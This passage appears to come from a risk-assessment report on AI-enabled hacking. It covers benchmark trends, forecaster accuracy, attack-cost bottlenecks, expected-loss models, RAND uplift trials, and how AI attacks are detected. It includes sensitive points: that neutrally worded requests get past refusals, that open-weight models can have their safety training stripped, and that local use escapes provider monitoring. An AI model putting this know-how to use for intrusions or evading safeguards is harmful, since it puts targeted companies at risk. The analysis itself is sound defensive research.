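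The Zero Energy result also adds no new point to the curve. Thesis9 notes that AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot say by how much. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so the difference between it and its successors may be smaller than the scores suggest. AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on the range. Building a network and breaking into one are different jobs. Comparing the five months people spent building this one with the five hours the model took to break in, as some press coverage did, therefore does not measure the model's speed or skill against a human attacker's.

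Besides the disabled safeguards and the missing security team, the test had other limits as a guide to real attacks. The set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they started roughly where an attacker who had already broken into the network would, although they had no login details. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer possible ways in but also less to search. AISI nevertheless regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

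AISI describes the change since April as a rapid advance. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) uses stronger language in its title and states that the progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

### What surveyed forecasters expected

Another way to predict test scores, besides fitting lines, is to ask people. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and analysed the answers of 421 people. In one question, respondents predicted the best score any model would reach by the end of 2025 on Cybench, the benchmark of 40 professional-level CTF tasks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the answers with the outcomes.

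| Benchmark | Score shown to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The forecasts were furthest off on hacking, where respondents underestimated AI performance on the benchmark by 20 percentage points. Yet half of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly.

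The forecast was too low partly because the survey started from the wrong baseline. It gave 35% as the best existing score because its organisers did not know that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points. The same rise from 45% would have given a forecast of 72%, so the wrong baseline could account for about half of the error.

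Epoch AI suggests two more causes, based on the few dozen respondents who explained their answers. Some reasoned from the benchmark's difficulty instead of extending its past trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because those would attract scrutiny. The second group may have judged the models' skill correctly and still given a low number, since the question was about published scores.

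The 82% outcome may also be slightly too high. Peters cites the same figure from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5, for which the company used only a subset of Cybench. If the survey's organisers relied on that result and the missing tasks were unusually hard, the score on all 40 tasks would be lower, but it would fall to 62% only if the missing tasks were a large part of the benchmark.

A much smaller group on the forecasting website Metaculus did better. The site's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* shows an estimate of 70.3% from eight forecasters. The latest estimate on the question's page, *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, is 82.6%, almost exactly the actual score. Forecasters could revise their answers as new scores appeared, so the later figure is poor evidence of foresight.

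The survey also asked whether OpenAI would rate any of its models as at least a "Medium" cybersecurity risk by the end of 2025. The median respondent put the probability at 60%. Binksmith and colleagues reported in their update that May that it had happened by April. That it happened so early in the period is consistent with the Cybench result, though one event cannot show whether 60% was too low.

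### Reasons to distrust the line

AISI calls its fitted curve an imperfect model and "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". It also says that no one can tell from the evidence when AI will reach a particular level of capability.

Each trend includes few models, which is one reason for caution. Peters had seven over more than five years, and AISI's fits also rest on a small number. With so few points, the starting date strongly affects the trend. Researchers who see that progress has sped up can start a new line where it did, and that line will be steeper. Late 2024 is a defensible starting point because reasoning models were a real technical change. But extrapolating from it means assuming that no similar change will follow, and one could come at any time.

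A curve that will later flatten can look exponential for years. Suppose the horizon is one hour today and will eventually level off at 100 hours. Under S-shaped (logistic) growth, it would reach 7.5 hours after three of the initial doubling times, compared with 8 hours under exponential growth. After five, the figures would be 24 and 32 hours, and after seven, 56 and 128. Measurements are too imprecise to detect the early differences, given that a larger token budget alone more than tripled GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon, so the slowdown would become clear only after the exponential forecast had already failed.

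Peters attributed the growth to larger models, better training methods and more computation while a model works on a task. If one of these stopped contributing, the doubling time could lengthen. The records to date show no slowdown in the growth of hacking skill. According to Thesis9, AISI sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing, though the data so far don't establish when a limit might appear.

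Extending the acceleration is even riskier. If the first doubling took 4.7 months and each one after that took 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into 47 months. No real process can continue that way, so a forecaster who assumes shrinking doubling times must also say when they will stop shrinking.

A single horizon per model also leaves out information. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical study of METR's method, describes the full curve of success against human time as a more complete summary than the 50% horizon. This matters for trends as well as individual models. Suppose the 50% horizon doubles in six months while the slope b rises from 0.6 to 1, meaning that models have become more reliable on shorter tasks. The 80% horizon would then grow 3.8-fold, a doubling time of about three months. Both doubling times would correctly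 describe the same progress. AISI's finding of an eight-month doubling time at both success rates suggests that this was not happening in its data up to November 2025, but later trends at different success rates may not be comparable.

Hacking also involves several skills that improve at different speeds. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of vulnerability research tests, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but was barely better at evading detection. It also did not succeed against fully hardened targets. A horizon measured on a mixture of tasks can therefore rise quickly even when a skill that an attacker may need is hardly improving.

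### The direction of the errors

Most recorded errors in forecasting hacking test results have been underestimates. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did better than AISI's trends predicted, and the newest models in Lyptus's study did better than that study's trends predicted. The median survey forecast for Cybench was too low, and AISI expected Zero Energy to last longer. Thesis9 reports that the institute repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during 2026. Peters's line was also too low, but mainly because of how he measured the horizon.

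These cases are weaker evidence of a lasting bias than their number suggests, because most of them reflect the same acceleration, which began in late 2024 and affected every company's models. Forecasts made by fitting a line to past data will be too low while progress is speeding up and too high once it slows. There may also be a selection effect, since a test that models master early attracts more attention than one that lasts as long as its designers expected.

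Respondents to the same survey overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified but were almost exactly right on mathematics and AI research tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports similarly mixed results for the project's own staff, who research AI's future and took part in the survey. They did well on Cybench compared with other respondents because their expectations were high, but some of them expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench. A forecast that all hacking skills would improve together would also have been too high on evasion.

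A forecaster can respond to past underestimates by assuming a shorter doubling time. AISI did this between November 2025 and February 2026, but its revised trend was still too slow. Even with a doubling time of three months, shorter than any published estimate, extrapolating from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would have predicted only about an hour by spring 2026, when Mythos Preview was completing tasks that take experts up to 12 hours.

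## What has to happen between a capable model and a real attack

Several things have to happen before a capable model causes harm, so even a perfect forecast of test scores would not predict attacks. An attacker has to get access to the model and have a reason to prefer it to their current tools. The model has to reduce the money or effort needed for a step that was holding attackers back. The attack then has to succeed despite the target's efforts to stop it. Finally, the extra damage has to exceed the damage defenders prevent with their own AI. A benchmark score shows whether a model can do certain tasks, which is relevant to most of these conditions but not enough to establish any of them.

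### Hazard, frequency and consequence

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who worked at the network equipment and security company Cisco, objected that many researchers present success on a hacking benchmark as direct evidence of risk. They started from how engineers assess risk in other fields. An engineer identifies a hazard, meaning a specific way something could cause harm, then estimates how often the harm will occur and how severe it will be. The makers of a benchmark identify a hazard when they choose what to test. The test results provide some of the information needed to estimate frequency, since attackers are more likely to use a model that works, but none of the information needed to estimate severity.

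To fill the gap, Lukošiūtė and Swanda proposed four further questions about the frequency of attacks: whether the model cuts an attacker's costs, whether it lets them attack many targets at once, whether someone with little training can use it, and whether it gets past defences at least as well as the attacker's current methods. To assess consequences, they asked whether the likely users are capable people who want to do great damage, whether the model makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it enables people who could not attack before.

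Lukošiūtė and Swanda applied these questions to one common use of AI, asking a chatbot for help with the technical problems in an attack. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 requests they wrote to resemble an attacker's. Each model complied with at least 90% of the requests, and the models' accuracy ranged from 33% to 55%. They rated the risk as moderate because such help made known methods somewhat faster but did not let an attacker hit many more targets or let a complete beginner carry out a whole attack.

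That rating is a qualitative judgement, and the people who made it expected that they had missed important factors. They also discussed the counterargument that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt, so researchers should test widely and treat the results as an early warning. They answered that research time is limited and someone has to decide which dangers to study first.

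Lukošiūtė and Swanda's answer is a good one for a laboratory choosing its next project. It is a weaker objection to the argument from capability trends, which doesn't treat a score as a measure of risk and only requires that rising skill makes attacks more likely. They accepted that it does. They said they would be more worried by a far more accurate open-weight model without safety training, or by automation of the work that ransomware groups do after breaking in. Since then, models have become much more skilled, and largely automated intrusions have been recorded since November 2025, so the risk has risen by their own criteria.

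### Adversarial examples and phishing

Lukošiūtė and Swanda supported their objection with two dangers that researchers had demonstrated but criminals had made little visible use of. The first is the adversarial example, an input such as a photograph altered slightly so that an AI system misreads it. A 2013 paper that made the problem famous had more than 18,000 citations by the time they wrote, over 7,700 of them in work on adversarial examples in image classification. Researchers had shown that such inputs might fool self-driving cars and malware detectors. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of a criminal using mathematically calculated adversarial examples to cause harm in a working system. People who wanted to fool a camera used simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

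The second case is phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that tricks the recipient into giving away a password, paying money or installing malicious software. Reports of phishing did not surge after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, even though chatbots can write such messages fluently in any language. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), a non-profit that collects phishing reports, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that had offered free web addresses. The APWG's numbers then stayed roughly stable.

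The loss of a free supply of web addresses had a much more visible effect on phishing than the arrival of ChatGPT. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concluded that writing the message was probably not the bottleneck. They cited the researcher Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their messages implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. Better prose would not help these scammers. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda also allowed that criminals might be adopting the technology slowly and that phishing might rise later.

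### What the phishing figures have shown since

Later figures only weakly support the idea of a delayed rise. APWG (2026) counted 3.8 million phishing attacks in 2025, about 1% more than the 3.76 million in 2024. Quarterly counts varied a good deal. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2025* (2025) gives 1,130,393 attacks for the second quarter, the most since the second quarter of 2023, and 892,494 for the third.

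Reported phishing rose in 2026. According to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), one month had the highest total since April 2023. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026) shows a 43% increase in phishing reports, from 1.54 million in February to April to 2.20 million in May to July. However, much of this increase was a recovery from a low point. The May to July total was only 9% higher than the 2.02 million reports the Center collected from August to October 2025. More than three years after ChatGPT's release, the volume of phishing was close to its earlier peaks.

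Volume is an incomplete measure, though. APWG counts each unique phishing website as one attack. If AI made messages more convincing and twice as many people fell for each site, the harm would double without changing the count.

Figures on money point to faster growth. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, APWG recorded an 88% increase in a type of fraud in which criminals use business email to request a bank transfer. The average sum they tried to steal rose by 45%, to $61,732. Together, these increases imply that the total sum requested grew about 2.7-fold. Phishing by text message rose by 40%. These changes cover a single quarter and don't show how much of the growth came from AI.

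Microsoft (2026) detected about 10.7 million business email fraud attacks in the first quarter of 2026, and most relied on generic, low-effort messages. Attackers can tailor the conversation once someone replies, but most were still not sending the carefully researched messages that Brundage and colleagues had expected.

### Whether the precedents apply to break-ins

In both precedents, AI offered attackers little saving. A mask is cheaper than a calculated adversarial image, and a scammer can copy a message that worked before. Breaking into a company's network takes days of skilled work, so AI could save attackers much more there. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cited a METR estimate that AI costs about one-thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks that both can do.

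Attackers have also shown that they will use AI to break into systems. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) begins with two cases from 2025 in which AI agents did much of the work. Adversarial examples have no comparable record of real attacks after more than a decade, so they are now a poor guide to automated intrusion.

The phishing precedent still shows that attackers can adopt a technology without a matching increase in attacks. They may be limited by a shortage of something that no hacking benchmark covers, such as web addresses, ways to launder money, or people to negotiate with victims. Predicting the effect of a more capable model therefore requires knowing which step limits the attacks in question.

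### Finding the bottleneck

AI companies consider bottlenecks in their policies, as researchers do in their work. For instance, OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity applies to a model that removes existing bottlenecks to attacking on a larger scale, according to Jackson and colleagues' list of the thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to locate these bottlenecks in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks and chose seven representative types of attack. They also selected 13 very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards and asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the days of labour and direct expenses a colleague of average skill would need to repeat each phase without AI. The researchers converted the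 labour into money at $500,000 a year and counted any phase that made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost as a bottleneck.

| Phase | What the attacker does | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | Prepares the malicious tools | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 18% |
| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to gain control | 10% |
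| Delivery | Gets the tools to the target | 8% |
| Command and control | Directs the tools from outside | 6% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting presence | 3% |

Each phase's share of the cost limits what AI can save there. If AI made weaponization free, an average attack would cost 36% less, and the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. If reconnaissance were free as well, the budget would pay for 2.2 times as many. For a tenfold increase, AI would have to remove 90% of the cost. A model with one outstanding skill would fall far short of that, because it would have to do nearly all the work in the five most expensive phases.

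These estimates are rough. Only one or two experts made the initial estimate for each attack, and a single case could distort the averages. The last phase, in which the attacker achieves their aim, cost an average of $525,000 with the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign included and $16,500 without it. The 13 attacks were also exceptional, so the shares may differ for everyday crime.

A phase can also limit attacks in ways other than cost. If defenders catch nine out of ten attackers in a phase that takes 3% of the budget, that phase stops most attacks, but Rodriguez and colleagues' rule would not count it as a bottleneck.

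The team also tested the model Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished tasks relevant to the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. It succeeded on 40% of the tasks about operational security, such as avoiding detection, but on only 6% of those about exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI would mainly help attackers work faster and attack more often, rather than give them new abilities.

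That result is now out of date, and the pattern of strengths appears to have reversed. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra did far better at vulnerability research than at evasion. Finding weaknesses and turning them into working attacks used to require some of the most expensive expertise, but evasion is now the more likely limit.

### From benchmark scores to expected losses

A more ambitious attempt to connect scores to harm came from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four quantities to give an expected loss per year:

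Expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

An attack has to get through several steps, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of getting through each one. Murray and colleagues took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They first estimated every quantity for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help. They then asked experts how the quantities would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular benchmark task and all the easier ones. The tasks came from Cybench and from BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards.

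Nine of the 43 experts the team approached agreed to take part. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons and answered again, in what is called a Delphi study. The team turned each answer into a probability distribution and combined the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer drew a random value for each quantity from one expert's distributions, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times to produce a range of possible losses.

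The human experts covered only one kind of attack, ransomware against a small or medium-sized company, and even that required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For all nine kinds, the team used simulated experts, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as five different specialists. Their answers implied that the best AI of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine cases, most of all in phishing by amateurs. None of the four quantities alone explained most of the increase across the cases.

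For ransomware, where the two groups can be compared, the human experts predicted much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' estimates were close to the humans' for the chance of completing a step but up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. If the humans are right, the estimates for the other eight kinds of attack are probably too low. For two of those eight, the simulated experts' estimates implied that AI would reduce losses. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that the simulated experts treated AI tools as a hindrance to attackers, and partly to their narrow ranges, which left out the rare, very large losses in the original estimates.

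The uncertainty in these estimates is much larger than the estimated effect of better AI. For the ransomware case, the simulated experts' estimates gave a 90% range of $9 million to $1.7 billion in losses a year with the AI of late 2025, a spread of about 200 times. Replacing that AI with one that could solve every task in both benchmarks roughly doubled the most likely loss, from $103 million to $196 million. Murray and colleagues therefore advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

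Some benchmark tasks are also only weakly related to the parts of an attack they are used to estimate. Neither benchmark tests persuasion, for example, so the team used Cybench's cryptography tasks to estimate how much AI would help a criminal extort a ransom, and acknowledged that the fit was poor. The risk models assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's abilities and that defenders don't respond. Both assumptions raise the estimated losses.

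The exercise is more useful for showing where the experts disagreed. Their answers varied more on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the size of losses than on the chance of completing a step. This may partly be because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the other quantities have no such limit. But the disagreement also suggests that further hacking tests would not resolve some of the largest uncertainties, such as how many more people will decide to attack.

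### A worked example

Murray and colleagues' figures for ransomware without AI can show why a large gain in one skill may have little effect. They assumed that ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year on small and medium-sized companies. About 6.4% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The 6.4% overall success rate is the product of the probabilities of success at nine steps. The lowest is 50%, for getting malicious code to run on the victim's machines. If AI halved the chance of failure at that step, the overall rate would rise to 9.6%. If AI halved the chance of failure at all nine steps, it would rise to 29%. A model that is somewhat better at every step can therefore be more dangerous than one that is perfect at a single step.

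Multiplying probabilities leaves out the limit on how much work a group can handle. Murray and colleagues saw no shortage of vulnerable companies and thought the number of attempts depended mainly on staff, since an average attempt takes one person about five days, much of it after the break-in.

Suppose a group attacks 200 companies a year, breaks into 120 of them (60%), and has enough staff to follow up 130 break-ins a year. On Murray and colleagues' figures, 10.7% of break-ins lead to a successful attack. The table shows what happens if AI makes the group ten times as productive at breaking in, at following up, or at both, assuming AI succeeds at the same rates as people.

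| Who does the work | Companies attacked | Break-ins | Break-ins followed up | Successful attacks | Loss to victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do both | 200 | 120 | 120 | 12.8 | $10.2m |
| AI gets in, people follow up | 2,000 | 1,200 | 130 | 13.8 | $11.1m |
| People get in, AI follows up | 200 | 120 | 120 | 12.8 | $10.2m |
| AI does both | 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 128 | $102m |

A tenfold gain at breaking in raises the loss by only 8%, because the group runs out of staff to follow up. A tenfold gain at following up has no effect on its own, because there are too few break-ins. With both gains, the loss rises tenfold. Models could therefore improve for years with little effect on crime, which could then rise suddenly when AI took over the last step that needed people. But another limit might apply, since someone would still have to negotiate 128 ransoms and launder the money.

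### People with AI, and AI without people

Experts' estimates of how much AI helps attackers can't replace measurements. The most direct way to measure this help is a randomised trial, in which some people attempt an attack with AI and others attempt the same attack without it. The difference in success or speed between the groups is the uplift from AI.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run at RAND, a research organisation, with funding from an AISI commission. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three practice attacks, each a chain of tasks. Half of them could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants ranged from novices to people with technical training, because the researchers wanted to study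 attackers below expert level.

The trial found little clear uplift. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them the basic knowledge or the motivation to get started but helped less with the work that followed.

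A statistically insignificant result means that chance could explain the difference, but AI may still have made one. If the 157 people had been split evenly into four groups, novices and technical participants with and without AI, each group would have had about 39 members. With completion rates of around 30%, chance could shift the difference between two such groups by about 20 percentage points in either direction, so a trial of that size could easily fail to confirm a real gain of 18 points.

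Research on hacking contests helps explain why AI did so little for many participants. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes teams that meant to work alongside an AI assistant but handed over whole tasks under time pressure. Whether this helped depended strongly on expertise. Skilled users gave the assistant detailed technical instructions, while novices gave it poor ones and failed more often. The user's own knowledge therefore limited how much the chatbots of 2025 could help.

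Within months, newer systems had largely removed that bottleneck for practice attacks. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands by itself. Using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved every challenge in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and intervened only when a process stopped responding. In the first study, people with some security training had spent up to eight hours on the harder challenges and almost always failed, even with AI.

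This is strong evidence against treating the first trial as a lasting reassurance. That trial studied people using chatbots, and by the time RAND published the results in May 2026, an attacker no longer needed to work that way. In the retest, as in the worked example, the gain became large only when AI did all the steps.

The second study also has weaknesses. No novices took part, so its claim about them is inferred from how simple the instructions were. In at least one case, a model saved time by building on another model's earlier work on the target. Nobody was trying to detect or remove the intruder, either. Sperisen and colleagues infer that unskilled people will soon be able to break into many systems that lack the latest patches, if they cannot already, but the retest did not measure attacks on targets with alert defenders.

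### Access and the open-weight lag

In the first RAND trial, half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts, so safeguards seriously delayed about one AI user in five. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had found that refusals depend heavily on how a request is worded. The three models they tested complied with only 8% to 34% of the openly criminal requests in an existing benchmark, but with at least 90% of the specific, neutrally worded technical questions that Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote themselves. An honest system administrator might ask many of these questions, so a developer could not block them all without obstructing legitimate work.

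Users can strip the safety training out of open-weight models, which removes even this obstacle, but these models lag behind the best closed ones. Lyptus estimated that one was 5.7 months behind. It also estimated that the time horizon had recently been doubling every 5.7 months, so such a model would handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could. AISI had earlier estimated the lag at six to ten months.

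Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. If open-weight models lag by six to ten months, they would match it between August and December of that year. By now, someone could therefore probably repeat RAND's retest without any company watching, although the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware or a rented server. The lag is in average test performance, and an open-weight model may be further behind on the long sequences of steps that make up a real attack.

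Open-weight models also make misuse harder to see. Lukošiūtė and Swanda noted that much of what researchers know about attackers' use of AI comes from the companies that provide the models. If attackers switch to models on their own machines, their use of AI could grow while the companies report less of it.

### Defenders' use of AI

Sperisen and colleagues point out that neither a CTF score nor RAND's retest accounts for the help defenders get from AI. Murray and colleagues left defenders' responses out of their models because they thought attackers would probably adopt AI faster. That may be true for a year or two, but a forecast of losses over a longer period would need to include both sides.

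In the worked example, the number of successful attacks would rise tenfold if AI did all of the group's work. To cancel that increase, defenders would have to cut the success rate after a break-in from 10.7% to about 1.1%. Modest improvements could be enough, because an attack still has eight steps to get through after the break-in and failing at any one of them stops it. If better defences made each step 25% less likely to succeed, the overall rate would fall about tenfold, since 0.75^8 is about 0.1.

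However, the calculation assumes that the improvements reach the companies that criminals attack. If half of all companies became impossible to break into and the other half stayed as they were, criminals who could tell them apart would attack the second half, and their success rate would not change. Ransomware criminals would still have plenty of targets, since there are tens of millions of small and medium-sized companies. Murray and colleagues also cite a 2023 British government paper that estimated that 10% of devices may still lack a patch four months after its release.

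## What a lack of recorded incidents can and cannot show

Until late 2025, people who doubted the warnings about AI-enabled hacking could reply that nobody had publicly documented a largely automated intrusion. They can still reply that nobody has publicly documented large-scale harm. The lack of recorded incidents is some evidence that attacks are rare, because many attacks would probably have produced at least a few reports. The strength of that evidence depends on how many attacks we would expect if the warnings were right, and on how likely anyone was to notice them and recognise that AI was involved.

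### The chance of an empty record

Take the hypothesis that m attacks of some kind are expected in a year. Each has a probability d of reaching the public record as an AI attack, which means that someone has to notice it, find out that the attacker used AI, and publish the finding. The expected number of recorded attacks is m × d. If the attacks are independent of one another, the number recorded follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, and the chance of recording none is:

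P(empty record) = e^(−m × d)

For five expected attacks, the chance of an empty record is 0.61 if d is 0.1 and 0.02 if d is 0.8. Under the rival hypothesis that there are no attacks, an empty record is certain, leaving aside false alarms. Someone who starts with even odds between the two hypotheses should, after an empty year, lower their belief in the attacks to 0.61 / (0.61 + 1), or 38%, if d is 0.1, and to 2% if d is 0.8. The last column of the table gives the corresponding results for someone who was 80% sure of the attacks at the start.

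| Chance of recording each attack | Chance of an empty record | Belief in attacks, from 50% | Belief in attacks, from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 38% | 71% |
| 30% | 22% | 18% | 47% |
| 50% | 8% | 8% | 25% |
| 80% | 2% | 2% | 7% |

Two people can therefore agree about the record and still disagree reasonably about what it means, if they have different views of d.

A lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence about rare attacks, even when detection is perfect. If a real threat would produce a very damaging attack once every ten years on average, a single year would still pass without one 90% of the time, so one such year should lower a 50% belief that the threat is real only to 48%.

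The formula also overstates how strongly an empty record counts as evidence against attacks if attacks come in campaigns. Suppose one group carried out all five attacks and either revealed itself or did not. With d at 0.8, the chance of an empty record would be 20% instead of 2%.

### How people find out that an attacker used AI

The most direct evidence comes from the companies that run the models, because they can see what a user asked for and what the model did. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and its own investigators. The sample leaves out other banned accounts that had too little detail to analyse. The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56%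 in the second, though Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the rise.

A company can monitor only its own models, and outsiders often cannot check its account. Only Anthropic detected the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), independent researchers disputed the disclosure because it gave them no technical traces to search for. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists news stories about these doubts alongside the original coverage. One concerns the claim that the attack was 90% autonomous, so the dispute was partly about the degree of automation.

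Incident responders, the specialists organisations call in after a break-in, see attacks from the victim's side. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases that the security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Its responders verified one use of generative AI, a deepfake video sent over social media, which the target reported so promptly that no investigation followed. Sophos thinks criminals do use AI to write phishing emails but calls this "nearly impossible to prove" in most cases. Responders also lacked logs in many investigations, and some firewalls kept records for only seven days or even 24 hours.

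The Anthropic and Sophos data overlap by eight months, yet Anthropic found hundreds of attackers using AI and Sophos found almost none. Both findings can be right, because work that attackers do on their own computers leaves little for a victim's investigators to find. In Anthropic's data, 69% of the accounts used the model to develop tools such as malware, and only 6.5% used it to move around inside a network. Anthropic also counted accounts rather than attacks, and some of the 832 users may never have harmed anyone.

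Researchers learn of other cases because attackers are careless. The security research group Cisco Talos collected records of prompts that attackers had left on their own machines (Biasini, 2026, *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*). Every operation in Check Point Research's digest came to light through an attacker's mistake or an AI company's monitoring, and none through the victims' own security controls.

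Careless attackers are therefore probably overrepresented in what researchers know. This bias also affects some of the sceptics' evidence. *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that Selena Larson, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, thinks attackers who rely on AI make many mistakes and show little sign of greater sophistication. She may be right about attackers in general, but those who made no mistakes were less likely to appear in the data. If AI does make attackers clumsier, though, they are also easier to catch, so a lack of recorded incidents would be stronger evidence that there are few of them.

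National agencies combine reports from victims with intelligence they cannot publish, so officials may know of attacks even when none have been publicly recorded. The NCSC drew on such intelligence for its January 2024 report. But agencies also miss a great deal. The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Justice Department finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement.

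Knowing that an attacker used AI does not show whether AI made a difference. Bengio and colleagues write that incident reports and threat intelligence "rarely allow for confident attribution", because unrelated factors may explain the same trends. They judged that AI very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes. They thought its contribution to the theft of data and passwords was limited and probably less important than other causes.

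Security firms also disagreed about AI's effect in 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reports that ReliaQuest, IBM and the insurer Resilience saw a large effect, while Sophos urged caution. ReliaQuest found that attackers took an average of 34 minutes to start moving through a victim's network, down from 48 minutes in 2024, and that 80% of ransomware groups used AI, automation or both. Ordinary automation is much older than today's AI models, so neither figure shows how much of the change came from AI.

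### The rule of three

Doctors face a similar problem when a complication has not yet occurred. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that a series of operations without deaths or complications does not mean zero risk. They recommended a simple formula from a 1983 paper. If an event has not happened in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n when n is greater than 30.

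If an event has probability p in each of n independent cases, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−n × p) when p is small. This chance is 5% when n × p is about 3, so the formula sets the upper limit for p at 3/n. For 0 events in 600 cases, the limit is 0.5%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no events in 600 cases would be less than 5%.

None of the investigations in the 661 Sophos cases verified a use of generative AI, so the rule gives an upper limit of about 0.45% on verified use. If responders could verify only one use in ten, AI might have played a part in up to 4.5% of cases, and if they could verify only one in a hundred, in up to 45%. Sophos's data are therefore fairly good evidence that AI rarely did anything conspicuous in these break-ins, but they are poor evidence of how often attackers used it in the background.

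The limit also holds only if the cases are independent and typical of the attacks in question. Sophos identified the vulnerability used in 52 break-ins, and about two-thirds of those involved the same vulnerability, which suggests that some attackers appear in the data many times. If the 661 cases came from only 200 separate operations, the limit would rise from 0.45% to 1.5%. Organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees accounted for 84% of the cases, so the cases are weak evidence about spying on governments or large companies.

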